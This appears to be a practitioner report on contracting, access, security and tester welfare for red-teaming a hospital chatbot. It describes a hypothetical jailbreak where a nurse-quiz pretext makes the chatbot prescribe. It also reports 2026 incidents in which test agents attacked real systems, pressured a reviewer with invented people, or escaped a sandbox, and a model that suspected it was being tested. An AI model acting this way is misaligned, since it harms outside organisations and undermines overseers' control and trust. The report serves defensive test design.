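### Which laws protect contractors

The hospital needs to write these exceptions into the contract because many whistleblower laws protect only employees, and most outside testers are contractors. The protection is uneven, as three US rules show.

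**Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in a court document filed under seal, or in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They have no criminal or civil liability under federal or state trade secret law, according to the law firm Cooley (2016). Contracts that govern confidential information must include a notice of this immunity or refer to a policy that does.

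The Act counts individual contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. A sponsor that leaves out the notice can still sue a tester, but according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, it can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages (an extra sum meant as punishment) from her under the Act. The notice is easy to include, so a US hospital should give it to every tester, even though a court might not consider every contest entrant a contractor.

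National Law Review points out that the immunity covers only trade secrets and doesn't protect people who talk to the press. A tester who sends a regulator an embarrassing screenshot with no commercial value may therefore need some other defence against a claim for breach of contract, even though one who sends the hospital's valuable secret instructions may have immunity. The immunity also doesn't apply if a chatbot is dangerous but breaks no law.

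**Securities law.** Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede "an individual" from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce an NDA counts as impeding. The rule isn't limited to employees, and National Law Review reports that the SEC has applied it to firms that impeded their own clients. According to an undated count in another National Law Review article, there have been nearly twenty cases over restrictive confidentiality agreements since 2015, so companies have reason to take the rule seriously. The rule would protect a tester who told the SEC that a listed AI company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported a wrong dose to a health regulator.

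**California's frontier AI law.** *California SB 53* (2025) bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

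The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use contractors for red teaming, but neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors. A contractor who works full time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but a specialist hired for three weeks probably couldn't. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection. SB 53 wouldn't protect the hospital's testers in any case, because the hospital doesn't train frontier models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and the danger they report can be to a single person.

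The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of the gap. It would protect current and former independent contractors from retaliation, and no contract could waive their rights. It would cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law. This would address a complaint, described by Sayidali and colleagues, from AI company staff that the risks they feared were not yet illegal. But the bill defines an employer as somebody who pays the individual for work, so a crowd tester who has won no prize might not qualify. The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

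### A jailbreak that survives the launch

Suppose one of the hospital's security specialists finds a jailbreak on 5 November. When she claims to be writing a quiz for student nurses, the unreleased chatbot breaks its ban on prescribing and recommends an antibiotic for a named patient. She reports it the same day. The hospital changes the chatbot and launches it on 1 December. Her permission to test has expired by then, so the hospital gives her new permission to try the public version. She tries the jailbreak again on 8 December and finds that it still works.

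The hospital has copied OpenAI's wording and added its exception for regulators, police and lawyers. Beyond that exception, what she may say depends on which OpenAI agreement the hospital copied.

| Whom she wants to tell | 5 November | 8 December, Supplier wording | 8 December, Receiving Party wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her contact at the hospital | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Her lawyer, a regulator or the police | Whatever they need | Whatever they need | Whatever they need |
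| Readers of an academic paper | Nothing without written approval | Nothing without written approval | The December results; the November results need approval |
| A friend at another security firm | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until she has published the December results |
| Customers on her paid training course | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until she has published the December results |

Under the Supplier wording, the tester must keep the jailbreak secret after launch, even though any patient can now trigger it. This is because she found it using a version that the hospital never released, and because it is part of her work product.

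The Receiving Party wording lets her publish the December results because they come from the public version, but she can't add that she reported the problem in November. Readers would learn that the chatbot has a flaw and might assume the hospital had only just found out, when she had warned it before the launch. A better clause would let her state when she reported any flaw that she can reproduce in the public version.

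If a stranger posts the same jailbreak online on 10 December, the trick itself is no longer confidential under either wording, because it became public through no fault of hers. But if she replied that she had found it a month earlier, she would reveal something that the post did not. If the hospital never gives its approval, she could say so in November 2028 under the two-year limit in the Receiving Party passage, but the Supplier passages have no such limit.

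### Why agreements are weaker with crowds

Adding testers makes a leak more likely, just as it makes finding a common flaw more likely. If each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 specialists (1 − 0.99¹²) and 87% with a crowd of 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

An NDA also does less to deter a crowd tester. She usually accepts it by ticking a box, perhaps without reading it, and a court may doubt that she agreed to a surprising clause in the small print. The hospital could put the rules on one page in plain language and ask testers a few questions about them before unlocking the chatbot. This would also prevent some leaks by people who hadn't understood the rules.

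Enforcement is harder still. If 200 people saw the same screen, any of them could have leaked a screenshot of it, and the hospital may know some of them only by a username. This is less of a problem with testing firms. OpenAI requires its suppliers to verify their workers' identities and bind each worker to confidentiality. A crowd platform could check identities too, but some good testers would refuse to take part.

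Even if the hospital identifies the leaker, she may live in a country whose courts are slow to enforce a foreign judgment. Suing her over a test that earned her $300 could easily cost a hundred times that, and she may have no money to pay damages. The hospital can more realistically withhold a prize or ban her from future tests. These penalties might worry someone who makes a living from bounties, but not someone who joined out of curiosity, and no penalty would remove the screenshot from the internet.

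A confidential testing arrangement can fail quickly, as it did with artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that on 26 November 2024, before Sora's release, a group of them posted a page on the AI platform Hugging Face that let anyone use their access. In an open letter quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), they called themselves "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They complained that OpenAI was using them to convince the public that Sora was good for artists.

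They also complained that hundreds of artists had tested Sora and given feedback without fair pay, and that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before anybody posted it, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reports that more than 600 artists signed the letter, though it is unclear how many of them had tested Sora.

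OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists had no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. It said they only had to use the tool responsibly and keep details confidential during development. The company also pointed to the free access it gave them and promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events. This reply addresses the charge of coercion better than the complaint about pay, because the artists could leave whenever they liked, but OpenAI still benefited from the work of those who stayed.

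The page was online for about three hours, according to Digital Trends, and strangers made videos and shared them on social media in that time. The artists had leaked a connection to Sora, which OpenAI could cut off. Leaking the model itself would have done much more damage, because nobody could have recalled the copies. OpenAI also paused access while it investigated. The Decoder reports that this apparently affected every early user, so artists who had kept their promise were shut out too. Neither Goldman nor The Decoder mentions any legal action against the group.

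The hospital could avoid both of the artists' practical complaints by paying for valid reports and limiting what it may remove from publications. Some testers may still leak information, so the hospital should show the crowd only what it could accept seeing published the next day. The 12 specialists can examine the chatbot's hidden instructions and unreleased features.

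## Providing access and a safe test environment

The hospital will give its 12 specialists more access to the chatbot than the crowd gets, and it has to decide how much more. That choice affects what the results mean, because an attack on an unfinished version tests something different from an attack on the product patients will use.

### Four versions of the product

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions that a sponsor can give to testers.

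| Version | What the results can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do and which dangers need attention | How safe the product will be, or the most the model can do, because it hasn't finished training |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | How well the filters around it will work |
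| Unreleased model with safeguards in both the model and the system | Whether the filters stop what the model lets through | Whether the company would notice an attacker and respond, since those defences may still be missing |
| Released product | How the complete product stands up to attack, including its monitoring and connected tools | Anything in time to protect the first users |

The hospital rents a finished model, so it probably can't offer the first version, but it can get some of the same benefit by letting the specialists use the chatbot with the hospital's own filters switched off. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to 4% of hostile messages and the filters catch 95% of those answers. Patients would then see unsafe answers to 0.2% of hostile messages. Testers who send 500 hostile messages to the complete chatbot should expect one unsafe answer, and they have a 37% chance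 of seeing none (0.998⁵⁰⁰). With the filters off, they should expect 20, which might be enough for a pharmacist to work out which medicines tend to produce unsafe answers. But 20 failures in 500 would greatly overstate the danger to patients, so the hospital should report the results with and without filters separately.

Tests of the released product can also miss some of what the model is able to do, because a public product's safeguards can hide it (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The product's usage limits may leave testers with too few results to draw a conclusion.

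### What specialists may need beyond that

Charnock and colleagues classify access by how far testers can see inside the model. With black-box access, testers send messages and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each fragment of text. White-box access opens the whole model and lets testers retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, the dangerous abilities that testers miss. Their paper concerns the most advanced models. The hospital's supplier would almost certainly refuse white-box access, but the hospital can still let testers inspect the parts it built itself.

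**Source code.** The earlier calculation gave 12 specialists typing messages only a 46% chance of finding the appointment flaw. A security tester who could read the booking tool's code might notice the missing identity check in an afternoon.

**Logs** show which part of the application failed. If a wrong dose reaches the screen, the log can show whether the filter missed it or flagged it but failed to block it.

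**Reasoning traces.** Some models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning traces, before they answer. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these samples, the traces showed clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Testers who saw only the answers would have found the result more reassuring than it was.

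**No stored prompts.** OpenAI says it has offered outside assessors "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't keep what they send. A testing firm that reuses its questions may want this, because a model trained on them may do well by remembering the answers. But without stored prompts, the sponsor can't check what the testers did or repeat a failure. As a compromise, the firm could keep its own encrypted record and hand over only the conversations in which something went wrong.

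Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, says it typically has 48 to 72 hours. Such short deadlines leave little time to rerun a doubtful result or check the test environment.

### Controls and what they cost the test

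Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, match the risks of outside access with controls. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They describe their risk ratings as indicative, since these are expert judgements. They conclude that every type of access carries some risk, and stolen passwords and accounts left open after a test make all the other risks worse. The controls they recommend are mostly standard in computer security, but each can make a test less informative.

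Separate accounts let the hospital tell testers apart and shut one out without disturbing the rest. The testers should still share one test copy of the chatbot, because nobody could find a leak between patients' sessions if each tester had a private copy. At some point, they should all use the shared copy at once.

Synthetic records protect real patients, but they tend to have too few of the faults found in real records. Suppose one real record in 2,000 contains a laboratory result in an old unit that the chatbot misreads. A hospital with 400,000 patients would have 200 such records. If it invented two patients for each of its 212 testers and included faults at the same rate as in real records, there would be an 81% chance that none of the 424 invented records contained the old unit. The hospital should therefore ask its records staff which faults they see and put each of them into several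 invented records.

Least privilege means giving people only the access their task requires. It limits the damage from a stolen password, but it can stop a tester halfway through an attack that a real criminal would finish. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the evaluation. The hospital's liaison could be given authority to approve extra access the same day.

Logging lets the hospital reconstruct an accident and reproduce a failure. But testers who know that the hospital reads everything may avoid embarrassing questions or save their best attacks for another client. The log also becomes a collection of working attacks. Hurel and colleagues rate the accidental exposure of evaluation results as a high risk, so only a few people should be able to read the log, and testers should know who those people are.

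Testers' access should expire automatically, because people forget to close accounts. The hospital should open new accounts for retests so that testers whose access has expired can check repairs. It should also keep a frozen copy of the version they tested for as long as the supplier still offers the same model, because nobody can confirm a result if that version no longer exists.

When the test ends, testers usually have to return or delete what they received. If they delete everything, they can't defend a finding that the hospital later disputes. They could instead delete the hospital's code and instructions but keep their reports and a short technical record of each run. Material that is illegal to possess needs separate rules.

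### Internet access without clear limits

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against real people or companies during outside tests. The attacker in these tests was an AI agent, which can take many actions before anyone notices.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. The instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack but, according to OpenAI, didn't explain how they could and couldn't use the internet.

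In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates don't reliably predict how often either model would act this way again. Some agents reused material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs weren't independent. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, although AISI found that others misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

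The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Monitoring specific to the exercise might have caught the problem sooner, but AISI had none.

### An isolated environment that was online

After OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in one of its own tests, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. All three involved Irregular's test environment. Irregular had meant to keep the environment offline, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. When Claude found real systems, it mostly assumed they were part of the exercise, and it broke into the systems of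 three organisations.

In four of the runs, Claude's fictional target shared a name with a real company's website. Claude took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. OpenAI says that in an Irregular test, one of its models also attacked a real website that shared a name with an invented target, and The Record mentions a similar disclosure by Meta.

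The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. Irregular's case would be a poor demonstration of a model's power, since Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques and Irregular says most leading models could easily have broken into the site.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had checked the invented name but missed the little-known website. The post attributes the disclosures by Irregular's customers to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents happened in a different scenario. The Record notes that Irregular's post examines only the incident with the shared name, so it doesn't establish what happened in the other two.

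Most of the public evidence comes from the organisations involved. About a month after its first report, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR. AISI has said it also plans a METR review of its own incident. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI has promised to review how it arranges outside tests.

### What the contract should require

Both Anthropic and Irregular believed the environment was offline, so stating this in the contract would have changed nothing. Somebody has to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before the first run and after every change, and record the result. The contract should name that person, because each side may assume the other has checked.

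Reading a sample of the records afterwards is unlikely to catch rare accidents. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of them. In a sealed environment, an alarm on outgoing traffic works much better, because every outside connection is a mistake.

AISI couldn't have relied on such a simple alarm, because its agents were allowed to go online. Irregular adds that existing monitoring tools flag most of what happens in a hacking test, since even permitted attacks look malicious. A sponsor that allows internet access therefore needs tighter limits on where agents can go, and live monitoring that can block them. AISI is now building both. The limits make the test less realistic, but that seems justified because they protect people outside it.

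A properly sealed environment can still fail, so an alarm is worth having even after the isolation check succeeds. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, distinguishes Irregular's faulty set-up from OpenAI's own July test, in which models exploited an unknown flaw to escape an environment with no direct internet access.

The instructions should tell agents truthfully whether they have internet access and what they may use it for. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. That is plausible but untested. Instructions can't replace a barrier, because in the four runs with the shared name Claude carried on after recognising that the system was real. Irregular plans to recheck invented names before each run, in case somebody has registered a matching website since the previous run. It would be simpler to use web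 addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register because internet standards reserve them, but a model may then guess that it is in a test.

The hospital's permission letter already tells human testers to stop if a record looks real. For an AI agent, the contract should require software that halts the run when the agent contacts anything outside the agreed systems, and name a person who can stop the whole test. AISI has also added checks that each task has a solution within the rules. Such checks would help with crowds too, since a prize that nobody can win honestly encourages cheating.

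Incident notices need a deadline. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about the incident involving OpenAI's models. AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The hospital could require a telephone call within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. It could also make the testing firm responsible for warning any outsiders it may have harmed, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins themselves.

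### Learning later that a test was faulty

Most incident clauses cover only the customer's own test. Irregular's customers shared a faulty set-up, so a problem that one of them found could affect the others. A commentary in SC Media proposes that testing firms should keep a record of every run, tell customers about serious faults in any environment their tests used, and work out on request which past runs a fault affected. The hospital could write:

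> The testing firm will keep a dated record of every run for two years, including the version of the test environment, its actual network settings and the safeguards in use. If the firm finds a serious fault in anything our runs used, it will tell us within three working days, even if it found the fault while working for another client. If we ask, it will tell us which of our runs were affected. It does not have to name other clients.

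This clause would be useful even if nobody were harmed. If the firm's software spent three of the 15 working days attacking an old copy of the chatbot, about a fifth of the results would apply to the wrong version. The hospital might then launch the chatbot based on those results.

The clause has drawbacks. A small firm may charge more to keep records for two years, and a strict deletion clause would destroy the evidence, so the contract must exempt these records. A firm might also avoid looking for faults that it would have to report. The SC Media commentary limits the duty to serious faults in a set-up that the customer's runs used. It is one writer's proposal, but it addresses a real weakness. The writer points out that large AI developers tend to get such answers through their relationships with testing firms, while smaller customers may not.

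### Leaks through vendors and contractors

Hurel and colleagues describe several leaks through outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers LLaMA, a language model under development, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This leak was permanent, unlike the Sora leak.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that an Anthropic contractor had left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in refining Anthropic's AI. There is no evidence that anybody misused it. The following month, Google reported that attackers had stolen digital keys belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the keys to take large amounts of data.

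The contractor and Drift weren't testing AI models for safety, so neither case shows how often testing firms leak. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents involving advanced models, so the lack of confirmed cases at testing firms isn't strong evidence that those firms are secure. A testing firm that holds a client's files or a permanent key could lose them in the same ways. The hospital should let testers view files on its own computers and give them keys that expire.

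### An access plan for the hospital

| Item | 12 specialists | Crowd of 200 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The planned launch version, and the same version with the hospital's filters off | The planned launch version only | Tests without filters help to locate faults, but a leaked screenshot of one would mislead patients |
| Code and hidden instructions | Security testers read them on the hospital's computers | No access | Reading finds flaws that typing may miss, and files are harder to leak if nobody can download them |
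| Logs | Their own conversations, the filters' decisions and any reasoning traces the supplier allows | Their own conversations | Specialists can see which part failed, while the filters' decisions could teach a stranger how to avoid them |
| Patient records | Two invented patients each, with realistic faults | The same | Nobody can expose a real patient, and the faults make up for some of the tidiness |
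| Internet | The test copy can reach only the supplier's model; a named employee checks this before each round | The same | A mistake in the booking tool can't affect a real clinic |
| Storage of messages | The hospital keeps them, except for a firm's reusable questions that expose no fault | The hospital keeps them all | The hospital can repeat failures without spoiling a firm's future tests |
| End of access | 5 p.m. on 20 November, with new accounts for retests | The same | A forgotten account can't become a way in |
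| Afterwards | Delete code, instructions and records; keep reports and run records for two years | Delete everything except their own reports | The hospital can trace a faulty test, and fewer people hold its secrets |

A test copy can't show whether staff will connect the live chatbot to the real records correctly. Before any patient uses the live chatbot, a security tester should log in to it as one invented patient and try to read another's results. The hospital would have to add these two invented patients to its real records, clearly marked so that no clinic books them in. It would also have to write the tester a new permission letter, because the first one excludes the live chatbot.

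## Protecting testers from distressing material

Invented records protect patients, but some testers will still have to work with distressing material. To find out whether the chatbot would give dangerous advice to a suicidal patient, somebody has to write to it as that patient, read the answer and try again in different words. Most of the hospital's testing, such as a security tester's attempts to cancel a stranger's appointment, is unlikely to distress anyone. The hospital should therefore work out which tasks could hurt testers and concentrate its help on those.

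### Writing the request as well as reading the answer

Most research on distressing online material concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts, pictures and videos made by other people break a platform's rules. Testers have to imagine the harmful request themselves, write it convincingly and keep pushing until the model complies. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. They argue that it carries risks of its own, partly because testers may start to see the cruelty they write as a reflection of themselves.

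Pendse and colleagues reason from other jobs and from experiments, and collected no new data from testers. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, the closest case to a chatbot. But stress during an experiment isn't the same as lasting harm. The comparison with soldiers who have killed people is weaker still because, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge, testers hurt nobody.

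### What testers have reported

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. The existing studies are small. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI models in the summer of 2023, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red teaming, often alongside the other work.

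Participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Being better at getting harmful answers could make testers feel worse about themselves. On average, though, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The researchers recruited partly through employers, so they may have missed people who had already quit because of the work.

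Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured people before and after they spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce the prejudice they faced in life. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

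Distress rose, with a standardised effect of 1.08, which researchers usually call large. Participants also became less confident that other people valued their group, although their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again.

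The study had no control group, so it can't show whether attacking the chatbot was worse than reading the same insults. It also had no long-term follow-up.

### The best judges may be the most exposed

Kim and colleagues' participants drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then disparages him to a friend. An outsider might not have thought of that scene. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. But they had no outsiders attack the chatbots, so they couldn't measure how many more flaws insiders find.

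The same knowledge made the insults harder to dismiss. One participant said that when the AI spoke, it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me". Failed attacks could also be distressing. A participant whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried to make a chatbot agree that he was inferior.

The hospital will face this problem with patients. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder might notice that a friendly answer about fasting encourages the illness, but she might also be the person it harms most. She should be able to take part if she wants to, but the hospital shouldn't assume that she does. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and concluded that the work falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Only two were women, so the interviews can't show how common the problem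 is. One of them described her discomfort when male colleagues presented pornographic material to the team.

Studies of moderators have stronger methods. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used established psychological measures on international and US samples, with clinical interviews and a comparison group in the United States. It documents possible effects on moderators' mental health and suggests that red teaming could carry similar risks, but this is an inference. The two jobs involve different tasks and different hours. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 61% of all respondents worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week, while the median for red teamers was 15 hours. Testers may suffer less because they spend less time on the material, or more because they write the attacks, and research on moderators alone can't determine the net effect.

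### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

Anthropic made an early attempt to protect crowd testers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study that collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowd workers asked to make a chatbot behave badly. The researchers first took advice from people who had looked after workers exposed to harmful content at technology companies. The instructions warned workers about what they might see, told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and suggested breaks, such as a walk or a cup of tea with a friend.

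Ganguli and colleagues thought that reviewing other people's attacks might be riskier than writing new ones, so they assigned reviewing only to a smaller group they knew better. The reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, shared a chat channel with the researchers, and could preview a conversation and skip it.

The paper says that the red team enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. But its wellbeing survey covered only the reviewing, with 49 responses from 15 people. Their average score for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is reassuring about those 15 people, but it is weak evidence of how the hundreds who wrote the attacks felt.

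The advisers had recommended paying for time, because quotas add stress. Ganguli and colleagues did this for the reviewers, but most of the attackers worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 conversations each. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so the most active may have spent about 60 hours on the task, which an average for the whole crowd would understate.

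### Eight safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested few of the usual safeguards on red teamers, so the case for most of them rests on common sense or on evidence from other jobs.

Testers need a specific warning to give meaningful consent. A tester can decide whether to take part if she is told "you will write as a patient who is planning an overdose", but "you may see offensive content" gives her very little information. Kim and colleagues put a warning in their advertisement and explained the risks again just before the session. They also used a trauma questionnaire to exclude seven applicants. They recommend all three measures but didn't test whether these reduced distress. Testers are entitled to a clear warning even if it doesn't reduce their distress.

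Letting testers choose their topics has also been recommended but not tested separately. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering alternatives. However, testers might all avoid the worst topics. Giving them prepared requests might help, since another interviewee found it reassuring to send attacks that somebody else had written. Automating the attacks would spare testers the writing, but somebody would still have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns that reviewers of automated attacks face exposure similar to that of manual testers, though it didn't measure this.

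A tester who cares about the work may not use her right to stop without losing pay. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who left early, but only one participant did, so at least four of the five people who had worrying reactions continued to the end. Somebody else should therefore check on testers.

Some evidence supports limiting exposure. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, mostly of moderators and data labellers, people tended to sleep worse when they had more hours of exposure a week (a correlation of 0.36) or longer unbroken stretches each day (0.43). These correlations are moderate and don't prove that the exposure caused the poor sleep. They also don't establish a safe limit, and in the Korean study 45 minutes was enough to raise distress.

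The evidence for blurring is better, but it covers only pictures. Kim and colleagues cite research on image moderation in which showing pictures in grey reduced the burden on workers without impairing their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess. The hospital's chatbot mostly produces text, which nobody can judge without reading it. The hospital could hide each answer on a sensitive topic until the tester clicks on it, so that she can choose when to read it, but this is untested.

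The evidence on breaks is mainly workers' opinions. Zhang and colleagues' respondents rated disconnecting from work 4.1 out of 5 for usefulness, the highest score of any coping strategy. Kim and colleagues offered a five-minute breathing exercise, but only after taking their final measurements, so they can't say whether it helped.

Debriefing gives testers a chance to talk about how the work felt. Pendse and colleagues also recommend "de-roling", which actors use to separate themselves from a character. A tester could use a separate username for attacks and log out when she finishes. This advice comes from the theatre, not from trials with testers. Informal conversation has a little more evidence behind it, because Pendse and colleagues cite a study of moderators that linked talking to coworkers with lower distress. But many moderators preferred to leave work at work, so nobody should have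 to describe what they saw.

The evidence on paid counselling is mixed. In the same study of moderators, having services available was associated with lower distress, but using them was not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that it fails. All 67 of Zhang and colleagues' respondents said they had access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". Moderators in other studies feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer, or that their stories would traumatise the counsellor. The hospital should therefore pay for counsellors who don't work for it and have experience with this kind of material.

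### Talking about the work under an NDA

An NDA can isolate testers when they most need support, because they may not feel free to tell even a partner why they are upset. Pendse and colleagues point out that confidentiality and insecure contracts make it risky for workers to speak openly or to campaign together for better conditions. They also suggest that NDAs may not cover feelings. That may be right, but a tester who relied on it would be taking a risk, and it is hard to explain distress without describing the material that caused it.

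The hospital could settle the matter with a paragraph like this:

> You may talk in confidence to a doctor, a therapist, a crisis line or a union representative about this work and its effects on you. You may describe what you wrote, read, saw or heard, as far as they need it to help you. You do not have to ask the hospital first or tell it afterwards. You may tell family and friends what kind of work you do and how it makes you feel. You may discuss any part of the test with the other testers on your team.

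The paragraph covers descriptions of distressing material but not copies, because some of the material is illegal to pass on. A union representative may not have a doctor's duty of secrecy, so the tester should share with the representative only what her complaint requires. The representative can still argue that the sessions are too long without publishing a working attack.

### Crowd testers are harder to protect

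The hospital will have met its 12 specialists but probably not its crowd testers, any of whom might be 16, recently bereaved, or living in a country where the hospital's helpline number doesn't work. Kim and colleagues had people trained in counselling psychology watch for signs of distress, but they acknowledge that this was feasible mainly because their study was small. The hospital could not watch 200 testers in a dozen time zones this way.

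The platform can at least verify that every tester is an adult. The hospital shouldn't collect 200 psychological questionnaires, because they would be sensitive health records about strangers. It could instead offer a self-check that shows the result only to the tester. It could also ask which country each tester is in and display a local crisis number.

Paying testers by result makes limits on exposure harder to keep. A tester who has spent three hours looking for flaws in how the application handles self-harm, and found none, has earned nothing, so she has a reason to continue for a fourth. Software could close her session, but she could still plan her next attack at home. The simplest answer is to offer the crowd no prizes for flaws involving self-harm, abuse or hatred and leave those topics to testers paid by the hour. The hospital would lose some unusual phrasings and some testers with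 direct experience of these topics. It could recover part of this by inviting a few crowd testers to join the hourly group after a proper conversation with them. The rest of the crowd might still come across something upsetting by accident, so they need access to counselling too.

### A support plan and budget

Suppose four of the 12 specialists volunteer for the sensitive topics. Each does two 45-minute sessions a day, three days a week, for the three weeks of the test, a total of 13.5 hours each. Zhang and colleagues' red teamers worked for a median of 1.5 hours a day without a break, so 90 minutes with a break in the middle seems practical, though nobody has shown that it is safe. The budget is based on rates of $100 an hour for testers and software developers and $150 an hour for psychologists and counsellors.

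| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and consent | One paid hour for each of the 12 specialists | $1,200 |
| Breaks | Half a paid hour for each of the four volunteers on nine days | $1,800 |
| Debriefing | One paid hour a week for each volunteer | $1,200 |
| Psychologist | 20 hours to give the briefing, lead the debriefings and check on volunteers | $3,000 |
| Counselling for specialists | Three people use six one-hour sessions each | $2,700 |
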